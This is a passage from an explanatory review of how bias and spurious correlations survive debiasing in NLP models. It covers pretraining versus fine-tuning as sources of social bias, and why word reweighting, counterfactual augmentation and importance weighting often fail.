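Steed and colleagues also tried to remove gender from the pretrained model's embeddings before fine-tuning. This reduced the model's tendency to link pronouns with occupations in sentences such as "she is a nurse", but it hardly changed the finished classifier. Male surgeons were still 1.3 times as likely as female surgeons to be classified correctly.

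They then used a regression to estimate how much of the classifiers' bias each source could explain. A 10% increase in the proportion of women in an occupation's fine-tuning biographies was associated with a 6.5% increase in the ratio. A large reduction in the pretrained model's bias, similar to what the embedding method achieved for nurses, was associated with a change of only 0.5%. These are correlations across occupations, which differ in many ways besides their share of women, but they suggest that the fine-tuning data matters more.

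Steed and colleagues balanced the fine-tuning data by discarding biographies of the more common gender in each occupation, but the pretrained model's bias barely changed (the correlation between its results before and after balancing was 0.94). They suggest that the proportion of women is only a rough measure of the bias in the data, since discarding biographies does not change how the remaining ones describe men and women.

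### Where pretraining does matter

The second task gives better evidence that pretraining can be a source of bias. The model had to decide whether a comment from Wikipedia's discussion pages was toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people away. The dataset has almost 130,000 comments. Steed and colleagues measured how often the model wrongly flagged harmless comments that mentioned any of 50 identity terms, such as "gay" and "Muslim".

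Steed and colleagues then removed every mention of these terms from the fine-tuning data, which goes further than balancing them. The pretrained model's pattern of bias across the terms stayed almost the same, with a correlation of 0.93 before and after. Without pretraining, the correlation fell to 0.09, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The pretrained model classified the word "gay" on its own as toxic. They think it had learned from the web that people often use the word as an insult.

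The model without pretraining was also much worse at the task, which weakens the comparison. Before any terms were removed, it was 67.4% accurate, compared with 94.3% for the pretrained model, so some of the change in its errors may be only because it had learned less. Pretraining was also not necessary for this bias. The model without pretraining showed the same biases as the pretrained one if even a small number of comments with a term like "gay" remained in the fine-tuning data.

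The difference between toxicity and NLI makes sense because web text contains many insults, so a model can learn in pretraining that a word often appears near hostile language. Web text contains much less that would connect "outdoors" with entailment, a link that comes mostly from how SNLI's workers wrote their sentences. Pretraining is therefore a more plausible source of social bias than of the lexical bias in the reweighting experiments.

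### Evidence from large language models

Since 2025, several research groups have tried to separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training in large language models. They measured habits of judgement, preferred answers and treatment of social groups rather than word clues in NLI, so their results are only indirect evidence about lexical bias.

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and separately on the other's, with three random seeds per combination. The biases should be similar among models that share instruction data if they come from fine-tuning, or among models that share a pretrained starting point if they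 come from pretraining.

Models resembled each other more when they shared pretraining than when they shared instruction data. Itzhak and colleagues measured this with a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when the members of a group are close to each other and far from other groups. The score was 0.104 when models were grouped by pretraining, 0.028 when grouped by instruction data, and 0.014 when grouped at random. Even 0.104 is close to zero, so the groups overlapped a lot. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size, and the experiment couldn't separate the effects of those differences from the effect of pretraining text. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned, which makes the result more convincing.

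Other studies follow a single model through its training. The OLMo 3 family is useful for this because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, published the model at each stage along with its training data. After pretraining, OLMo 3 goes through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then training on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

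Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, asked the 7-billion-parameter model to make thousands of arbitrary choices, such as naming a random popular butterfly. They called a preference "deep" if the model kept giving the same answer when they put the question in everyday scenarios, and "shallow" if it did not. After fine-tuning, the model chose the monarch butterfly every time when asked directly and 93% of the time in the scenarios.

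Between the end of pretraining and the end of training, deep preferences rose from 9.8% to 12.6% of the questions, and shallow ones rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. Vo and colleagues also found that further fine-tuning intended to make the answers more diverse reduced deep preferences by 4.5 percentage points and shallow ones by 10.3. These results fit the idea that pretraining leaves some biases that later training doesn't easily remove, but they also show that later training can add many more. Most of the biased answers could not be traced to any single fine-tuning example.

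Gender bias shows a similar mixture. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, had the same model write stories about people in 15 occupations without stating their gender. The odds that the person was a woman were 2.31 times as high after supervised fine-tuning as after pretraining, and 3.14 times as high at the end of training. For an occupation where the pretrained model wrote about women half the time, that share would rise to about 70% and then 76%. The differences between occupations persisted, so later training changed the overall rate without removing the stereotypes.

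The fine-tuning data doesn't obviously explain the shift. Gadhia and colleagues found that it contained only 7.7% more female than male words, and most of the 15 occupations appeared in it mainly in connection with men. As with reweighting, simple counts in the training data were a poor predictor of what the model learned. Some of the first increase may have come from the prompts, because the pretrained model can't follow instructions and was instead given the opening of a story to continue.

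Different biases can change at different stages, even within one model family. *Monocultural Biases* (2026), a study of hiring decisions, reports that OLMo's age bias became significantly worse during supervised fine-tuning and hardly changed afterwards. The measured effect of a candidate being female stayed almost constant throughout, at 0.026 in the pretrained model and 0.024 in the final one. The effect of being Black fell from 0.020 to roughly zero during supervised fine-tuning.

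How researchers measure bias may also affect where it seems to come from. *Social Bias or Social Desirability* (2026) reviews evidence that later training can reduce explicit bias while leaving implicit bias in place. It suggests that models may learn to give socially desirable answers when a question openly mentions race or gender. A bias that seems to disappear after fine-tuning may therefore still show up in a less direct test.

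The most direct way to test the role of pretraining is to change the pretraining text, but this is usually too expensive. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, reduced the cost by training small models on about 100 million words. Removing the roughly 3% of sentences that were toxic or hateful significantly reduced the models' preference for stereotypes. Removing the same number of harmless sentences lowered performance by about as much but did not reduce bias to the same extent, so the reduction seems to have come from removing the toxic content itself. Trhlik and colleagues measured bias in the pretrained models without fine-tuning them for a task. In Steed and colleagues' experiments, reducing bias in the pretrained model made little difference to the classifiers after fine-tuning.

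## How can a correlation survive after each word has been balanced?

Balancing a word divides its weighted examples evenly between the labels, so the word on its own gives no information about the label. But particular combinations of that word with others can still favour one label, and a large model can learn them. Serrano and colleagues offer this as a possible reason why their models stayed biased, including the LSTMs trained only on the reweighted data.

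### Word pairs in a balanced dataset

Schwartz and Stanovsky illustrate the problem with a sentiment dataset of four examples:

| Text | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| very good | Positive |
| very bad | Negative |
| not good | Negative |
| not bad | Positive |

Each word appears once with each label, so a classifier that adds up one score per word can't get all four examples right. A model that uses word pairs can get them right by memorising each pair's label, but it will then fail on new text. If it has learned that "very good" is positive, it will wrongly label "not very good" as positive. It can only guess the label of "good", because it has learned nothing about single words.

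A model that had learned what "not" and "very" mean would also classify the four training examples correctly, and the new ones too. The training data gives no reason to prefer either model. Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that the same applies to longer phrases, such as "worst day ever".

This example shows that word pairs can predict the label even in a dataset where each word is balanced. It doesn't explain why a single-word bias would persist, or why reweighting might worsen the bias from word pairs.

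### How balancing words can unbalance a pair

The table below uses invented numbers to show the arithmetic. At first, four of word A's six examples are positive, while word B is balanced. Doubling the weight of the negative examples that contain both words balances A but makes B lean negative. Doubling the weight of the positive examples that contain only B then balances B again.

| Examples | Positive : negative before | Positive : negative after |
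|---|---|---|
| A without B | 2 : 0 | 2 : 0 |
| A with B | 2 : 2 | 2 : 4 |
| B without A | 2 : 2 | 4 : 2 |
| All examples with A | 4 : 2 | 4 : 4 |
| All examples with B | 4 : 4 | 6 : 6 |

Both words are now balanced, but the pair has gone from 2:2 to 2:4.

No choice of weights can balance both A and the pair of A and B without discarding data. Every example of A without B is positive. If those examples have a total weight of w, the negative examples of the pair must outweigh the positive ones by w to balance A, so the pair is balanced only if w is zero. The softmax formula that Serrano and colleagues used always produces positive weights, so it could make this surplus very small but never remove it.

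If examples with A but not B occurred with both labels, weights could balance them separately from examples with both words. But in real text, many word combinations are rare and occur with only one label, so the problem is likely to be common.

This small example doesn't reproduce the bias that Serrano and colleagues measured. A originally leaned positive, but the pair now leans negative, so a model that learned the pair would do worse on A's usual examples than on its unusual ones. The original bias can survive if A still leans the old way in most of the contexts where it occurs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that A occurs in 120 examples and that reweighting multiplies the weight of every negative one by five:

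| Examples | Positive | Negative before | Negative after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A without B | 90 | 10 | 50 |
| A with B | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| All examples with A | 100 | 20 | 100 |

A model that predicts the heavier label in each row will answer "positive" when B is absent and "negative" when B is present. On test examples in the original proportions, it gets 90 of the 100 usual examples right but only 10 of the 20 unusual ones. Without reweighting, it would have answered "positive" when B was absent and guessed when B was present, for average scores of 95% and 25%. Reweighting therefore cuts the gap from 70 percentage points to 40, but a large bias remains even though A is perfectly balanced. (Examples of B without A would have to offset B's new lean towards negative.)

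### What happened to word pairs in the real datasets

Serrano and colleagues checked whether reweighting had affected bigrams, which are pairs of adjacent words. They randomly drew 200 bigrams from each dataset, choosing only from those that occurred at least once with every label. They measured how far each bigram's label shares were from those of the whole dataset, before and after reweighting.

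| Dataset | Average bigram imbalance before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.059 | 0.122 | +107% |
| QNLI | 0.134 | 0.173 | +29% |
| QQP | 0.215 | 0.224 | +4% |

The bigrams became less balanced in all three datasets while the single words became more balanced. Serrano and colleagues suggest that the models learned the biased bigrams and picked up the single-word bias along with them.

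They call this only a possible explanation, and the evidence for it is correlational, because no experiment in the paper tests whether the models used these bigrams. The results across datasets also don't fit it very well. On QQP, the bigrams barely changed, yet RoBERTa-large remained strongly biased. On QNLI, they became 29% less balanced, yet RoBERTa-large showed no bias. However, the LSTM trained on QNLI did remain biased, and QQP's bigrams may have been imbalanced enough from the start to sustain the bias.

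The measure also counts a bigram as imbalanced whether it favours the label that its words used to favour or a different one. In the first invented example, the pair's new correlation is in the opposite direction to A's old bias, so a rise in bigram imbalance does not by itself show that the original bias persisted in the bigrams.

Some of the imbalance may also be due to chance. Most distinct bigrams are rare, so a random sample of them will contain many rare ones. With two equally common labels, a bigram that occurs ten times would have an average imbalance of about 0.12 even if it had no connection with the label. That is close to QNLI's starting figure of 0.134. Unequal weights make chance imbalances larger, because a few heavily weighted examples can dominate a rare bigram's total. A model could memorise these accidental patterns, but they wouldn't consistently help it on new examples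 with the usual labels.

There is good reason to think language models can learn word combinations. In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) made copies of a text dataset that preserved only the interactions among up to a chosen number of words. They found that transformers learn simpler interactions first and keep learning more complex ones after progress on the simpler ones has levelled off. However, their models learned from raw text rather than labelled examples. Researchers could test the bigram explanation directly by balancing bigrams as well as words, then checking whether the gap between usual and unusual examples closes.

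Serrano and colleagues also conclude that reducing bias in words and longer phrases at the same time is probably not feasible. The arithmetic supports this for combinations that occur with only one label. But the researchers balanced only single words, so they didn't establish how much an optimiser targeting both could reduce the bias.

### When is balancing one feature enough?

The difficulty extends beyond word pairs. In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) worked out two conditions that together make balancing a feature sufficient. First, once we know the value of the balanced feature, only the genuine evidence in the input can add information about the label. Second, among examples with the same label, the genuine evidence does not vary with the balanced feature.

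Text will rarely meet the first condition. Even after a developer balances "nobody" in SNLI, other negation words and the hypothesis's phrasing may still indicate contradiction.

Schrouff and colleagues tested this with images of handwritten digits. The model had to decide whether a digit was smaller or larger than 5, and a strip of red or blue noise at the top of each image correlated with the answer. They then removed the correlation from the test images and measured accuracy on the combination of label and colour where the model did worst. Balancing the colours raised this worst-group accuracy from 38.0% to 83.6%, so balancing can work very well when the colour is the only shortcut.

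They then added a green cross whose position also correlated with the label. When they balanced the colour and ignored the cross, worst-group accuracy was only 55.5%. In another version, the colour depended on both the label and the factor they were balancing, so one colour appeared with only one label even in the balanced data, and worst-group accuracy was zero.

They also proved that balancing can create statistical links between previously unrelated features, much as the reweighting did with A and B. Developers may miss these side effects if they check only the features they set out to balance. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, lists this as an open problem. According to the survey, removing known shortcuts can lead a model to use unknown ones, and standard evaluations mainly confirm that it avoids the known ones.

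### Edited examples can add correlations

Counterfactual data augmentation can have the same problem, even though it adds new examples instead of reweighting old ones. When someone edits a sentence just enough to change its label, every word they leave alone appears once with each label, but the words they change do not. If many people make the same kind of edit, the changed words become new clues to the label.

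Joshi and He studied SNLI examples that online workers had edited to change the label in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021). One premise describes a woman standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. Changing "eating" to "drinking" in the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" turns an entailment into a contradiction. If most of the edits change the verb, a model may learn to look only at verbs and miss that changing "two" to "three" also creates a contradiction.

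In a simple linear model with genuine and spurious features of equal strength, training with the edits can produce a larger error than training without them if the edits cover less than about 77% of the genuine signal (measured by its squared strength).

They then fine-tuned RoBERTa on 700 SNLI examples and 700 edited versions of them, all using the same type of edit. A model trained on edits that inserted words was 79.3% accurate on new examples of that type, but only 55.0% accurate on edits that changed a negation. A model trained on 1,400 ordinary SNLI examples instead scored 74.9% and 69.3% on the same two tests.

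The edits also strengthened two well-known correlations in SNLI. Most hypotheses with a negation word were already contradictions, and the edits increased that share. The share of entailments also rose among hypotheses with more than 90% of their words in the premise.

The stronger negation correlation affected the trained models. Joshi and He tested them on MNLI examples in which the hypothesis contained a negation word but did not contradict the premise. Accuracy was 63.3% after training on ordinary examples and 55.7% after training on the same number of examples with edits included. On a second test, which added the irrelevant phrase "and false is not true" to each hypothesis, the accuracies were 57.5% and 49.6%. Results varied by up to 4.6 points between random seeds, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but accuracy was lower with the edits on both tests.

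These results come from small datasets and edits that workers chose freely. Including more types of edit improved accuracy on MNLI even when the number of examples stayed the same, so a more varied set might avoid some of the harm. But in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) found that adding edited examples helped no more than adding a similar number of ordinary ones, and could make models less robust on difficult test sets.

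### Balancing every combination

If balancing words leaves the pairs, and balancing pairs would leave groups of three, a developer might try to balance every combination. Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that this would leave nothing to learn. Their example is XOR, a function of two inputs that is 1 if the inputs differ and 0 if they are the same:

| Input | Label |
|---|---|
| 0 0 | 0 |
| 0 1 | 1 |
| 1 0 | 1 |
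| 1 1 | 0 |

Each input value appears equally often with both labels, so only pairs of values carry information about the label. To balance the pairs too, Schwartz and Stanovsky add a copy of each example with an extra symbol and the opposite label. The pair "0 0" then occurs once with each label, and no pair predicts the label.

Strictly speaking, this data still contains a pattern, because the extra symbol reverses the label. The label now depends on combinations of three features instead of two. But this can't continue indefinitely, because a whole document is also a combination of words. If every combination up to the length of the longest document is balanced, nothing in any document can predict its label.

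This argument rules out complete balancing, but Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether partial balancing could remove the spurious correlations and preserve enough of the task. They also accept that balancing removes some spurious correlations and can help models generalise.

Balancing can go further in tasks that compare two inputs than the XOR example suggests. Schwartz and Stanovsky describe VQA2.0, a dataset of questions about images in which each question is paired with two images that give different answers. For "Who is wearing glasses?", one image might show a man with glasses and the other a woman with glasses. Every word and phrase in the question then occurs with both answers, but a model can still learn the task by looking at the images. In principle, an NLI dataset could do the same by pairing each hypothesis with three premises, one for each label. A sentiment dataset can't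 use this method, because the text that needs balancing is also the only evidence for the label.

Removing every shortcut may also be unnecessary. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analysed a linear model that adds up the strength of the genuine evidence and of each shortcut, with a minus sign for shortcuts that point to the wrong label. The model answers correctly if the total is above zero, so it is always right if the genuine evidence is stronger than all the remaining shortcuts combined.

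Before that point, removing one shortcut can make the model get some examples wrong that it previously got right. Suppose the genuine evidence has a strength of 1 and two shortcuts have strengths of 1.5 and 1. If the stronger shortcut points to the wrong label and the weaker one to the right label, the total is 1 − 1.5 + 1 = 0.5, and the model answers correctly. Without the weaker shortcut, the total is −0.5, and it answers incorrectly. Researchers call this the "Whac-a-Mole" effect. Alavi proved that removing more shortcuts in this way never lowers worst-group accuracy, though it can lower accuracy on other groups.

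That result is encouraging for partial debiasing, but it may not carry over to reweighted text. Alavi's model assumes edits that randomise one shortcut and leave everything else unchanged, whereas reweighting a sentence changes the influence of all its words. The experiments with neural networks also used images rather than text.

### Are some of these correlations worth keeping?

Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that complete balance would be undesirable even if it were possible. People leave a great deal unsaid, so readers need default assumptions. When they wrote in 2022, "Joe Biden" was a sensible answer to "Who is the president of the U.S.?", although it would be wrong in a conversation about 2019 or the television series *The West Wing*. Similarly, people are usually, but not always, happy to receive a gift. Completely balancing the data would prevent a model from using these associations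 when it has no other information.

This is a good argument for keeping knowledge about the world, but it gives little reason to keep the correlation between "cat" and contradiction in SNLI, which comes from how workers wrote the false captions. Balancing an NLI dataset also doesn't necessarily erase what a model learned in pretraining about presidents or gifts. And defaults can make a model too confident. Schwartz and Stanovsky gave a sentiment model the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which could be praise or criticism. The model labelled it positive with 99.99% confidence, and three methods for interpreting its prediction all ranked "great" or "surprise" among the three most influential words. Schwartz and Stanovsky would prefer models to decline to answer or ask for more information in such cases.

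Eisenstein separates two easily confused properties to decide more precisely which correlations matter. A word is uninformative if it doesn't predict the label on its own. The label is invariant to a word if changing that word would leave the label the same. Balancing aims to make words uninformative, but a developer who wants a model to ignore "pizza" in restaurant reviews cares about invariance.

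A word can predict a review's sentiment even if changing the word wouldn't change the sentiment, as in the pizza example. Conversely, if negated and plain sentences are equally common in positive and negative reviews, neither "isn't" nor "disappointing" predicts the sentiment on its own, but changing either one reverses it. The words in "not bad" and "very good" behave the same way in Schwartz and Stanovsky's balanced dataset. Developers therefore can't use word counts to determine which words a model should ignore.

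*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) applies a similar distinction to debiasing. A director's name is irrelevant to whether a film review is positive, so balancing it should lead to similar accuracy whatever the name. But the hypothesis "The differential will not grow" may contradict a premise only because it contains "not", and a model that ignored the word would make mistakes. The model should instead learn to combine "not" correctly with the rest of the sentence.

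This also makes it harder to tell whether balancing has worked. To give a sentence with "not" a different label, a writer has to change some of the other words, and the new words may make the sentence harder to understand. Joshi and colleagues found a large effect of this kind for word overlap. When the two sentences shared most of their words but the first did not entail the second, RoBERTa-large was 93.6% accurate on examples from MNLI and 56.2% on HANS, a specially written test set. HANS uses constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as "The senators were helped by the managers", so the lower score may reflect unfamiliar grammar as well as reliance on overlap.

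Schwartz and Stanovsky generally defend default assumptions, but they make an exception for social bias. A link between an occupation and a gender may be as real a pattern in text as the link between gifts and happiness, but developers may have good reason not to want a model to rely on it, for instance when it translates a sentence or helps to decide on a loan. They consider balancing a legitimate goal in these cases but expect it to have limited success, because balancing the words that refer directly to gender does not balance the combinations of other words.

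## Do example weights still matter once a model fits all its training data?

Word pairs are one possible reason bias could survive reweighting, and long training is another. Weights change how much each example's error counts, but a large model can often reach interpolation, where it classifies every training example correctly. If training continues long enough after that, the weights may lose their influence, and the model may end up much like one trained on the original data. This could happen even if the weights balanced every word and word pair perfectly.

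### Why the weights drop out

The argument is easiest to follow for a linear classifier, which multiplies each input feature by a parameter and adds the results to get a score. A positive score means one label and a negative score means the other. An example's margin is its score, with the sign reversed if the correct label is the negative one, so a positive margin means a correct answer. The logistic loss for an example with margin m is log(1 + exp(−m)), which is very close to exp(−m) when m is large. Most neural network classifiers use this loss or cross-entropy, its version for more than two labels.

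Suppose the data is separable, meaning that some choice of parameters classifies every example correctly. Doubling those parameters doubles every margin and lowers the loss without moving the boundary between the labels. The loss therefore has no minimum, and gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, keeps making them larger.

Let R be the overall size of the parameters, and let mᵢ be the margin that example i would have if they were scaled to size 1. If example i has weight wᵢ, the total loss is approximately

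Σ wᵢ exp(−R mᵢ) = Σ exp(−R (mᵢ − ln(wᵢ)/R))

A weight therefore has the same effect as changing the example's margin by ln(wᵢ)/R, which shrinks towards zero as R grows. The examples with the smallest margins then account for nearly all the loss, so training pushes the boundary as far as possible from the closest examples. This maximum-margin boundary depends on where the examples are but not on their weights, as long as every weight is positive.

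Wang, Chatterji and colleagues give a shorter argument, which covers whole-number weights, in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021). Giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, and extra copies in the same place don't change which boundary is furthest from the closest examples.

For a small example with two groups, imagine 100 positive examples at position 1 on a line and one negative example at position −1. The classifier's score at position x is s(x − b), where b is the boundary and s is the steepness. If the negative example has weight w and the others have weight 1, the loss is roughly

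100 exp(−s(1 − b)) + w exp(−s(1 + b))

For a given steepness, the loss is lowest at b = ln(w/100)/(2s).

| Steepness | Boundary if w = 1 | Boundary if w = 100 | Boundary if w = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.46 | 0 | 0.46 |
| 50 | −0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 500 | −0.005 | 0 | 0.005 |

At low steepness, the weight matters. Without extra weight, the boundary is close to the single negative example, and a weight of 100 moves it to the midpoint. At high steepness, the boundary is near the midpoint whatever the weight.

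However, getting there takes a very long time, because the steepness in this example grows with the logarithm of the number of training steps. Going from 5 to 50 at a constant learning rate would take more than 10¹⁹ times as many steps. Xu, Ye and Ruan proved a general result of this kind in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021). For a linear classifier on separable data, the difference from the maximum-margin solution after t steps is at most of the order of 1/log t, and the weights affect how large it can be. They also found that weights have a lasting effect on any part of the data that the classifier can't separate, because reducing errors on some examples there increases errors on others.

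### Do weights lose their effect in real networks?

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) looked for this effect in neural networks. They trained an image classifier on 5,000 pictures of cats and 5,000 of dogs, for 1,000 passes over the data. In different runs, they gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other, then measured how many test images the model classified as dogs.

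The weights had a large effect early in training, but it faded. By the end, most weighted models labeled images "dog" about as often as the unweighted models did. The effect began to fade long after the models reached perfect training accuracy, so fitting all the training data was not enough by itself to cancel it.

The models also tended to agree on individual images. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of models trained with the same example weights but different random seeds. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote over nine seeds for each weighting before calculating the 82%, which removes some random variation and so tends to raise agreement.

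They then tested which training choices would preserve the effect of the weights. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, restored some of it. This fits the derivation, because the penalty stops R from growing without limit. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, doesn't limit the size of the parameters and did not restore the effect.

In a ResNet, a different type of network, the weights still had some effect after 1,000 passes. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network. They couldn't fully explain this, since the parameters in the ResNet's final layer still became large.

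These remedies are awkward to use because a developer who wants one group to count ten times as much would have to find the regularisation strength that achieves this, and Byrd and Lipton saw no principled way to choose it. The experiments also weighted whole classes in data where the classes were already mostly balanced, and they didn't test whether weights could stop a model from using a shortcut.

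### Weights that change during training

Some methods adjust the weights during training. Group distributionally robust optimisation, for example, gives more weight to whichever group currently has the highest loss. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) studied fixed and changing weights together in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*. ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, here means ordinary unweighted training.

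Their simplest result is for a linear model with more parameters than training examples and a squared loss, which penalises the squared difference between the model's output f(xᵢ) and the label yᵢ. At each step, the parameters θ change as follows, where η is the learning rate and qᵢ is the current weight of example i:

θ(new) = θ(old) − η Σ qᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) xᵢ

No matter how the example weights vary, each training step only adds multiples of the training inputs xᵢ to the parameters. If no input is a linear combination of the others, exactly one set of parameters reachable this way fits every label. Any weighting that brings the training error to zero must therefore lead to the same model as ordinary training, although the parameters may take a different path to it.

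Zhai and colleagues demonstrated this with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Ordinary training, fixed weights and group distributionally robust optimisation all led to the same linear model. A weak L2 penalty (0.1) didn't change this. With a strong penalty (10), the three models remained different, but they no longer fitted the training data exactly.

They proved a similar result for very wide, fully connected neural networks, provided that the example weights settle to positive values and the learning rate is small. Regularisation changes the outcome only if it makes the model fit the training data noticeably worse. If the training loss still falls below a small value ε, the model's predictions differ from the ordinary model's by at most on the order of √ε.

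The proofs cover less than the paper's title suggests. Very wide networks of this kind behave almost like linear models, and Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not carry over to ordinary networks. The proofs also assume that training continues indefinitely. They cover the logistic loss without regularisation only for linear models, because a network's parameters would grow without limit under this loss and the linear approximation would break down. The proofs make it plausible that weights can stop mattering in a text classifier, but they don't establish it.

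### Larger models can do worse on rare groups

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, tested directly whether reweighting stops image classifiers from relying on shortcuts. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, the task was to identify whether a person was blond, and hair colour correlated with gender. In Waterbirds, the task was to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appeared against water. The researchers divided each dataset into four groups, by hair colour and gender in CelebA and by bird type and background in Waterbirds. They then weighted the examples so that each group contributed equally to the loss.

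They then varied the size of the model. For CelebA, they made a neural network's layers up to 96 times wider. For Waterbirds, they trained a linear classifier on up to 10,000 random combinations of features from a pretrained image network.

With example weights, larger models were more accurate on average but less accurate on the worst group. On CelebA, the smallest model had a worst-group accuracy of 74.4%, while the large models that fitted all the training data scored below 40%. On Waterbirds, the highest worst-group accuracy was 73.4%, from a model with 90 random features, and no model that fitted all the training data did better than 57.6%. Without weights, worst-group accuracy was poor for models of every size, below 50% on CelebA and about 56% on Waterbirds.

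The large models classified the rare training examples perfectly, yet did badly on new examples from the same groups. Sagawa and colleagues concluded that the models had memorised the rare examples and used the shortcut for the rest. They attribute this to training favouring solutions that require less memorisation. A shortcut that works for nearly all the examples may leave far fewer exceptions to memorise than a genuine but noisier feature.

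Suppose a hypothetical training set has 100 examples. The shortcut points to the correct label in 90 of them (the usual examples) and to the wrong label in the other 10. The genuine feature points to the correct label in 80% of each group. Each feature either adds its parameter to the score or subtracts it. Every example also has a unique detail that the model can use to memorise its label without affecting any other example.

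The maximum-margin solution gives every example a margin of at least 1 with the smallest possible sum of squared parameters. If the model gives the shortcut a parameter of 1, that parameter alone fits the 90 usual examples. Each of the 10 exceptions then has a margin of −1, and raising it to 1 takes a parameter of 2 on the example's unique detail. The sum of squares is 1² + 10 × 2² = 41. If the model uses the genuine feature instead, it has to memorise 20 examples, and the sum is 1² + 20 × 2² = 81.

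| Training data | Cost of using the shortcut | Cost of using the genuine feature |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 examples, with any positive weights | 41 | 81 |
| 10 usual and 10 unusual examples | 41 | 17 |

The best solution for all 100 examples is a mixture, with a parameter of 0.66 for the shortcut and 0.28 for the genuine feature. Memorised details don't help with new examples, so the model follows the shortcut whenever the two features disagree and gets every new unusual example wrong. Giving the unusual training examples nine times as much weight doesn't help, because the weights aren't part of the quantity being minimised.

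The same reasoning might apply to "nobody" in SNLI. A model that treats the word as a sign of contradiction has only 13 exceptions to memorise. If the model has enough capacity, memorising them may be easier than learning to compare the sentences correctly in every case.

Sagawa and colleagues tested the explanation on artificial data with 3,000 examples, 90% of them from the majority groups. A small model had the highest worst-group accuracy, 71.5%, while very large models levelled off at about 45%. When they replaced the spurious features with random noise, or made the groups equal in size, a large model had the highest worst-group accuracy.

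They also proved that, in a simple linear setting, a large enough model gets at least two thirds of the worst group wrong, while a small one trained with the same proportions gets less than a quarter wrong. The proof requires a very strong correlation, with no more than about one exception in 2,000 examples, and a shortcut with very little noise. They note that models may also rely on shortcuts for other reasons, such as when the genuine pattern is more complex.

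### Why discarding examples can work better than upweighting

In the invented example, discarding 80 of the 90 usual examples changes the outcome. The shortcut still has 10 exceptions, but the genuine feature now has only 4, so using it requires much less memorization. The best solution then gives the shortcut a parameter of exactly zero, and the model is 80% accurate on new examples from both groups. Weights could have the same effect only if some of them were zero, which would mean discarding those examples.

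Sagawa and colleagues found the same pattern in their image data. They cut every group to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the CelebA training set and 4.6% of Waterbirds. Larger models trained on these subsets did better on average and on the worst group.

On CelebA, a large model trained on this small sample had a worst-group accuracy of 84.9%, compared with 74.4% for the best reweighted model. Their average accuracies were almost the same (88.9% and 88.7%), but both were lower than the 95.4% that ordinary training reached on the full data. Byrd and Lipton also found that removing examples of one class changed their models' predictions, and that reweighting to compensate did not reverse the change.

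This comparison covers one known shortcut and four groups. Balancing thousands of words by discarding examples would be much harder, and it would not make the rare examples more varied.

### Making the weights count again

Wang and colleagues argue that interpolation itself doesn't make weights ineffective. They blame the shape of the usual losses, which fall exponentially as the margin grows, and propose a loss that falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/m^α for large margins, where α is a positive number. The weighted total for large margins is then roughly

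Σ wᵢ/(R mᵢ)^α = (1/R^α) Σ wᵢ/mᵢ^α

R is now a common factor, so making the parameters larger doesn't reduce the relative influence of the weights. In the example with 100 positive points and one negative point, setting α to 1 makes the boundary tend towards −0.65 if the negative point has a weight of 1, 0 if it has a weight of 100, and 0.65 if it has a weight of 10,000, and these differences remain however long training lasts.

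They also proved that, in a simple setting with two clusters of points, the maximum-margin classifier misclassifies at least one in eight test examples if one class is rare enough. With the new loss, the error tends to zero as the dataset and the number of features grow together, but this requires much larger weights. If one class is ten times as common as the other, each rare example needs about 10³ = 1,000 times the weight of a common one, instead of the usual 10.

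The researchers tested the loss on neural networks that fitted all their training data. One task was to classify cats and dogs, with ten times as many cats as dogs in training. The other used 2% of CelebA, with 33 images in the smallest group. The test sets were balanced. Some runs raised the usual weights to a power of 1.5 or 2 to make them larger. For comparison, they also tried early stopping, which keeps the version of the model that does best on validation data.

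| Training method | Accuracy, cats and dogs | Accuracy, CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, no weights | 60.5% | 79.6% |
| Cross-entropy, usual weights | 57.8% | 79.3% |
| Cross-entropy, usual weights, early stopping | 62.5% | 84.9% |
| New loss, usual weights | 60.4% | 80.7% |
| New loss, larger weights | 63.0% | 82.7% |
| New loss, larger weights, early stopping | 63.5% | 85.9% |

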